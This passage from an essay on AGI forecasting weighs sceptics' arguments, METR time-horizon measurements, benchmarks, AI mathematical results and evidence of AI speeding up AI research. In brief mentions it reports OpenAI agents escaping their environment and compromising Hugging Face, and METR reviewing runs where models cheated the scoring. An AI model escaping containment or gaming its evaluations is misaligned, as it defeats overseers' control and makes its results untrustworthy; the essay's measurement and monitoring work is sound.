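Limits on computing power have a similar gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 calculations to decide which models it covers. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer calculations than that to train, including some of the most capable models in the world.

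Neither company's proposal requires anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived. But OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds people, and perplexity cannot show how AI's abilities compare with people's. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models of the time predicted text better than people did, so AI was already superhuman by that measure when it could barely hold a conversation.

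## The view that current trends cannot support such forecasts

A score can improve smoothly for years without anyone being able to tell from it which abilities will come next. Yudkowsky made this objection about perplexity, and other critics extend it to nearly every chart of AI progress. They accept that AI capabilities have grown, often very fast, but reject forecasts based on those measurements because today's methods may not lead to the abilities people fear, the growth may stop, or new abilities may take decades to change much outside the laboratory.

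### Climbing trees to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, accused it of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat every improvement in a program, however small, as progress along a line that ends in human-level intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened such reasoning to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

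Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, concluded that limited early success cannot predict final success, because an unnoticed serious problem may lie ahead. A monkey climbing a tree does get a few metres closer to the moon, so the measurement is correct, but it can climb no further once the branches run out. For AI, Dreyfus thought the problem was common sense. The expert systems of the 1980s ran on rules that human specialists had written down. They failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on a great deal of knowledge they had never put into words.

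Mitchell treats first-step thinking as one of four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. The other three are assuming that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts; assuming that intelligence is entirely in the brain, when it may depend on the body too; and giving programs and tests hopeful names. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that a researcher who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead everyone, including himself. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether it still looked like understanding.

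A critic needs more than the tree-climbing analogy to show that current AI progress cannot lead to AGI. Good evidence would be a necessary ability that stays near zero while everything else improves, or a method that depends on something that runs out as capabilities increase.

Lasting memory, which even Astra lacks, is the best candidate for the missing ability. Automatic checking is the support that might run out. Developers can train models very effectively on problems whose answers software can mark, such as programs and formal proofs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between such problems and open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This version of Dreyfus's argument has the advantage that it could be proved wrong, since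 Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

The usual reply to Dreyfus is that AI has kept advancing. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. She was right about Deep Blue, whose chess machinery was of little use for anything else. But OpenAI developed GPT-3's basic method into models that prove theorems and work out unfamiliar games, so calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence looks reasonable in hindsight. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) makes a similar point with a table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omits programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, which had become some of AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

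Dreyfus wrote in 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, a claim that is very hard to maintain now. A series of increasingly capable systems deserves more attention than a single early success, even if none of them is AGI.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Even on the right path, progress can stop. The airspeed record rose for decades as engineers replaced propellers with jets, but it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor in every period and never slows down. A logistic curve, the most common kind of S-curve or sigmoid, starts in almost the same way but flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is

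growth rate = k × (1 − y/L),

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the very beginning. While y is tiny compared with L, the part in brackets is almost 1 and the curve is practically exponential.

METR originally estimated that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

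| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of the initial rate | Doubling time at that rate | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months | 100-fold |
| 10% | 90% | 7.8 months | 10-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10% | 70 months | 1.1-fold |

When the curve is at 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which lengthens the doubling time from seven months to 7.8. Measurements of AI are far too noisy to detect that difference. Yet the curve is only 22 months from its turning point, where it reaches half its ceiling and growth starts to tail off.

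Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem can be even worse, because real processes need not follow the logistic formula. If a process grows at full speed until it is halfway to its ceiling and only then starts to slow down, curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 would be identical until they reached 0.5. Even with perfect data up to that point, a forecaster could not tell which ceiling was right. They also found that people who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point close to the present. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the real turning point arrived.

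That finding is a reason to be cautious about the best-known attempt to find a turning point in AI capabilities. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's turning point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Ge and colleagues' curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself, so the newest models dominate the result. Missing a two-hour horizon by ten minutes adds 100 to the total error, while missing GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds by a minute adds only 1. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile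 exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

They also explain why progress might slow, which is more valuable than the fitted date. In their model, AI's overall ability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. If base models improve by 40% a year and reasoning methods by 50%, the product grows by 110% a year, because 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1. When base models stop improving, growth drops to 50%, and when reasoning methods stop too, it drops to zero unless a new technology has been invented. On this view, people who extend the exponential are implicitly assuming further inventions.

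In the fitted model, the turning point for base models falls in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently improved twice as fast as before, which is evidence against a general slowdown by then. But it does not refute the model, because a new invention could have driven the improvement.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens. But he argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that this does not make the flattening likely to begin just as somebody analyses the data. He thinks anyone who does not understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the trend in AI from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. By this rule, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is 7/(7 + t), which gives a 50%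 chance of at least seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

The rule's estimate depends on when the trend began. If it began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, as Ge and colleagues' account might suggest, it was about twenty months old when Alexander wrote. The rule then gives a chance of about 55% that the trend ends within two years. The calculation is a reasonable objection to assuming that the ceiling is near, but it cannot replace evidence about chips, electricity, data and research methods.

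A ceiling on AI ability is also reassuring only if it is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Even if growth were logistic, the forecasters would still be right to worry if automating AI research took twice today's ability and the ceiling were ten times today's ability.

### From a new ability to a changed economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not base their argument on a limit to AI capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that readers who adopted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them had probably misunderstood it, since the view does not depend on models being weak.

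Narayanan and Kapoor describe several stages between what a model can do and what happens to society, which forecasters often skip. A large language model is a method with certain capabilities, and a code editor built on it is a product, or application. Products then spread through society, which is called diffusion, starting with early users such as people who make simple apps for themselves. Organisations change how they work only later, and the history of electricity shows why this takes so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

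Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss another cause of delay. Products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before their developers can fix them, and people are reluctant to be the test subjects.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AGI. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because an atomic explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. They think the arrival of AGI will be neither obvious nor immediately consequential. Whether a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, for example, depends on the world as well as the system. An AI cannot do a medical researcher's job if society won't let it run experiments on patients. No laboratory test could therefore show that a system had met this definition, and a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments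 no reason to change their plans.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" partly by abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Society can withhold those permissions however impressive the abilities become, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without supervision.

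This is a strong argument against predictions that most office workers will lose their jobs within months of an announcement. It is weaker against other forecasts, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They explained that slow diffusion supports only their view of the labour market. A criminal with a hacking program does not need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They want governments to strengthen defences throughout society rather than restrict which models companies may release. But a government must estimate what attackers will be able to do to decide which defences to build first, so this approach also requires forecasts.

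Automated AI research is another exception. It would take place inside a few companies that already use their own models intensively, so slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay it. Narayanan (2026) said in his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks with the past. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and he doubts that any achievement in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to "continue improving quickly" and were founding an organisation whose work will include looking for early signs of self-improvement.

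The blogger theahura (2026), a critic of the framework, argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only real disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. In theahura's view, no human jobs will be left if it does, and companies could build such AI by paying people to record their work and training models on the recordings. But a machine may be able to do a job long before anyone lets it. Still, the argument exposes a weakness in the comparison with electricity. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could help with the software development, retraining and reorganisation that now slow its adoption.

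The distinction between capability and power is also incomplete. People decide what an AI may do but can fail to enforce that decision, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped their environment and compromised Hugging Face.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expected a fierce argument between Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts very rapid progress, and the more sceptical Ege Erdil. Erdil thinks AI will probably not automate all work until about 2040, but he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, at around 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both think either figure is high enough that society needs a plan.

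### Does AI learn too slowly?

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that no amount of computing power can make up for how slowly current methods learn. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

The post's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recordings of human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the top league. A person who played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of practice. Even by that estimate, which deliberately overstates human practice, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did. The comparison is somewhat unfair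 to AlphaStar, because human players have also spent years learning to see, plan and guess what others intend, and AlphaStar started with none of those skills.

The post gives five reasons why developers can't simply supply 2,500 times as much experience:

- Electricity is limited. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
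- Models cannot learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text.
- Many skills leave few records. Psychotherapy sessions and business negotiations, for example, usually take place in private.
- Real work keeps changing. Top players met AlphaStar repeatedly and may have learned to beat it, while AlphaStar stayed the same.
- Models generalise badly. The post says that after trillions of words of output, no language model had produced a single correct new idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field.

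The post's claim about new ideas covered every field, and mathematical results a year later show that it is false. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. That same month, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT, a central problem in logic, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Computers can check mathematical proofs, so these results do not show that AI is equally original in fields where checking is hard.

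The electricity argument depends on methods staying the same. Ord's figure is a good reason to doubt that companies can keep scaling up one kind of training, but they can also find ways to get the same result with less computing. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under California's computing threshold, which suggests that this is already happening.

Slow learning also matters less when a company can train a model once and then copy it as often as it likes. Suppose a person needs five years to learn a job and an AI needs 2,500 times as much experience, or 12,500 years. If software can simulate the job, 50,000 copies of the AI can gather that experience in three months. This would not work for psychotherapy, because nobody can simulate a patient accurately enough or collect 12,500 years of real sessions. The objection is therefore much stronger for work that leaves few records and is hard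 to simulate than for programming or hacking.

The evidence is most divided on adaptation. Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games shows that a trained model can learn some new things as fast as people, but its lack of lasting memory would put it at a disadvantage over time. In a hundred matches spread over a month, a human opponent would improve, while a model like Astra would begin each match with only its notes from the previous ones. Developers may solve this problem soon, or it may take them decades. The post is right that nobody knows which, but that uncertainty does not support odds of a thousand to one against.

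### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have a financial reason to get AI right, and one market should be especially revealing. In 2023 the economist Basil Halperin and two colleagues argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI for decades. Halperin told Roytburg in September 2026 that the best place to look for such expectations is the real interest rate, the rate that remains after subtracting inflation. The reasoning runs as follows:

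1. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow.
2. Companies that expect rapid growth also want to borrow, so that they can build factories and data centres before their rivals do.
3. With more borrowers and fewer savers, lenders can charge more, and the real interest rate rises.
4. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to the real rate.
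5. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, long-term real rates should therefore be near 10%.
6. They are far lower, so investors do not expect it.

Economists often write the relationship as r = ρ + θg, where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, ρ (rho) measures people's impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. Halperin's rule corresponds to θ = 1, so if ρ is 1%, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%.

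Share prices are a worse guide because they combine several effects, and a real AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall. AI companies could compete away their profits, as Halperin thinks Uber and Lyft partly did. Higher interest rates also make distant profits worth less today. A profit of $1 billion in twenty years is worth $673 million now at a rate of 2%, but $149 million at 10%.

Real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points between 2021 and September 2026, according to Roytburg, but they started from an unusually low level. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was about −1% at the end of 2021, so the rise leaves it at roughly 2% to 3%. Most of the increase came in 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation. The yield had already reached about 1.5% when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

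The increase in 2026 is harder to interpret. *AI交易和高利率，下半年必须有一个先死？* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the ten-year real yield rose by a third of a percentage point in the first half of the year. The strategist David Woo attributes this mainly to strong economic data, which he traces to tax breaks for business investment and less political uncertainty. He also thinks the AI boom has pushed rates up. But even the part of the increase due to AI may mostly reflect how much companies are borrowing for data centres today, rather than how fast people expect the economy to grow in 2035.

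If investors were badly wrong, someone could make a fortune by betting against them. For example, if the real yield rose from 2.5% to 7.5%, an inflation-protected bond that makes its only payment after ten years would lose about 38% of its value, and an investor who foresaw the rise could profit by betting against such bonds. But that investor might have to absorb losses for years first, and people who are sure of fast growth control little money compared with the size of the bond market. Fear can also make interest rates a less reliable guide to what investors expect. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, and nervous investors may buy government bonds for safety, and both would hold rates down.

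In any case, a modest chance of explosive growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI adds five percentage points to growth during the second half of a ten-year bond's life. By Halperin's rule, that adds 20% × 5 × ½, or half a point, to the yield. Rates have moved by several times as much for other reasons since 2021. Current rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect 10% growth within a few years, but they cannot rule out that investors see a one-in-five chance of it.

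Interest rates also reflect only expected economic effects. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly through the economy, it could become extremely capable while growth and interest rates stay normal for years. A wave of AI-assisted crime would not raise growth either.

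## What measurements of AI progress show

Interest rates reflect investors' expectations of AI, but researchers can also measure its current abilities. The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons, to which Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve. A time horizon expresses a model's ability in terms of how long tasks take humans, which is easier to interpret than a score of 85% on an unfamiliar test.

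### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has six steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.
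3. METR gives each model a set of tools and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

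The curve in the fourth step has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of little more than a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the result.

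A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

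METR counts a task as long only if people could not easily divide the work among themselves. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From two hours to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks and got almost the same long-run doubling time, 196.5 days instead of 195.8.

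By then the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. But Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the faster rate. The set contained few very long tasks, and only 5 of the 31 longest had lengths based on timing people, while METR had estimated the rest. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

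The next update, on 20 November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added that capabilities were "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

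The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change how quickly they double.

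An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish sooner than typical professionals. METR would then underestimate how long those tasks usually take, and so underestimate the newest models' time horizons. True growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

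Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models were passing through this range around 2024, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration that year. It cannot explain the rapid growth of 2026, because the best models were by then far beyond thirty minutes.

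### From a working day to a working month

The best models passed a horizon of eight hours, a full working day, in early 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 21 times as long, so the horizon has to double roughly 4.4 times to reach it. That takes 31 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 18 months if each takes four. Only 2.1 doublings are needed if we start from the 40-hour working week in November's update.

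| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 4 | Months at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.4 | 16 | 18 | 31 |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

If we count from Astra's release in September 2026, the lower row gives a date between spring and late 2027. This assumes that growth continues at one of these rates. If the horizon is following a logistic curve, it may reach that level much later or never.

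The dates also apply only to 50% success, which is too low for most employers. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the 80% horizon is considerably shorter than the 50% horizon. In the example above, where b is 1, it is a quarter as long. The horizon would therefore have to double two more times before a model could do month-long tasks with 80% success, which adds 7 to 14 months. If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers, the dates move by another four to eight months in either direction.

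The most important assumption is that METR's tasks resemble real work. METR warns that they are much "cleaner". They come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours and someone who knew the project less time.

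In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to estimate this gap by comparing the horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if horizons in real research grow as fast as those on benchmarks, they would take 18 to 35 months to reach today's benchmark level. These are one commentator's estimates, and the companies' figures measure different work from METR's, but a correction of even half as many doublings would matter more than the error bars on METR's plot.

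### Paid projects and a combined score

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the freelancers whom clients paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Opus 5.5.

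This is strong evidence that AI is also improving at tasks a program can't score. Fable 5.2 still falls short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because it fails to match the professional on nearly six projects in ten. Freelance projects also start with a client's written requirements and end with a finished product, which makes them better suited to AI than many jobs without such clear boundaries, such as office management.

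The best score on the index doubled about every three months, and at that pace it would pass the maximum of 100% in about four more months. Its growth therefore has to slow as it nears 100%, even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets around such ceilings by combining many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates every AI's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together from the AIs' test results. Researchers can then compare two AIs that never took the same test, as long as results from other AIs link the tests they did take. When one benchmark is saturated, harder ones still separate the best models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

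However, nobody can say how much of an improvement four points represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure whose units always represent the same improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis thinks that without such a measure, nobody can establish whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling.

The same results can correctly be described as slowing or steady progress, depending on the scale. Suppose three successive models solve 50%, 75% and 90% of a set of tasks. The gains are 25 and then 15 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. But the odds of success triple each time, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1, so progress is steady on that scale.

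Lewis's objection applies to claims about the shape of a curve, including the claim that AI is slowing down, but not to claims about order, such as that Astra is ahead of Sol on Epoch's index. Forecasters also don't need a universal scale to predict when a model will first break into a particular kind of network, because the break-in either happens or does not.

### Problems that nobody had solved

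Unsolved problems in mathematics have an advantage over any benchmark, because no model can have memorised the answers. In autumn 2026, AI solved several famous ones. A faster method for 3-SAT refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and researchers had relied on it to show that many other problems are hard. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days.

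In October, OpenAI's AI showed how to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer than the usual n log n steps. By late November, OpenAI had proved that about n√(log n) operations are both necessary and sufficient for the standard type of circuit, as Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026). A start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. The start-up's system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, was also settled with the help of AI in November.

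These results add to the evidence that AI can produce new ideas, but they are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but outsiders don't know how many others the models attempted, so they can't calculate a failure rate as they could for a benchmark with a fixed list of questions.

Some of the most impressive projects also depended heavily on having many agents work at once. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of agents took 24 days to put the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, into a form that a computer could check. One person would need many years to do this. But staff directed the agents and the work could be divided up, so by METR's rule the project does not show that a model has a time horizon of years.

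Mathematicians disagree with the companies about what such results measure. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real aim of mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard has the same problem of construct validity. Researchers can usually assume that a person who proves a great theorem also understands the subject and can explain it, teach it and ask good new questions, but they have to test an AI for each of those abilities separately.

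### Easy questions and unreliable answers

Models that prove famous conjectures still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers collected 544 such questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

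If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and passed the others, it would score 97% however often anyone asked. If it instead had an independent 3% chance of error each time, it would get only 86% of questions right five times in a row, since 0.97^5 is 0.86. The fall in the models' scores therefore means that their errors must be at least partly unpredictable, as the commenter on Daily Nous complained.

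Problems with vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. This fits a remark in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Models fail at some problems of spatial reasoning or everyday physics that people solve in seconds, but can quickly finish other work that would take a person a very long time.

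Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. They built their own test from questions that models had got wrong, so its failure rate is probably higher than the rate for easy questions in general. Whether the ceiling or the floor matters more depends on what happens after an error. A mathematician can let a model attempt a proof a thousand times and keep the one that passes a computer check, so only the ceiling matters. A hospital that uses a model to read prescriptions gets one attempt per patient and may not notice a mistake, so it needs to know the floor.

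### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps people build better AI, the doubling time should shrink. It has shrunk from about seven months to 3.6 months, but bigger budgets and new training methods could also have caused this. Only the companies have the records needed to separate the causes.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

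Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace, rather than 1.9 times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

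The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lewis's objection also applies here, because calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down.

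Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the rest of the case. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data on released models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the scores of unreleased models makes the trend line look steeper instead. A single jump would put AI ahead of the old trend by a fixed number of months, while a steeper line would put it further ahead every month. Runaway self-improvement would require the line to keep getting steeper, which one year of data cannot show.

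METR thought the evidence was strong enough to matter for safety rules. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

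Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI was not significantly speeding up its own progress. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

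The two labs may have had different experiences. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would be consistent with a large speed-up at one company and little at others. The labs also used different indices, and both had a recent model above the earlier trend, so they disagree partly about what caused the improvement. Google's situation may also have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the October report did.

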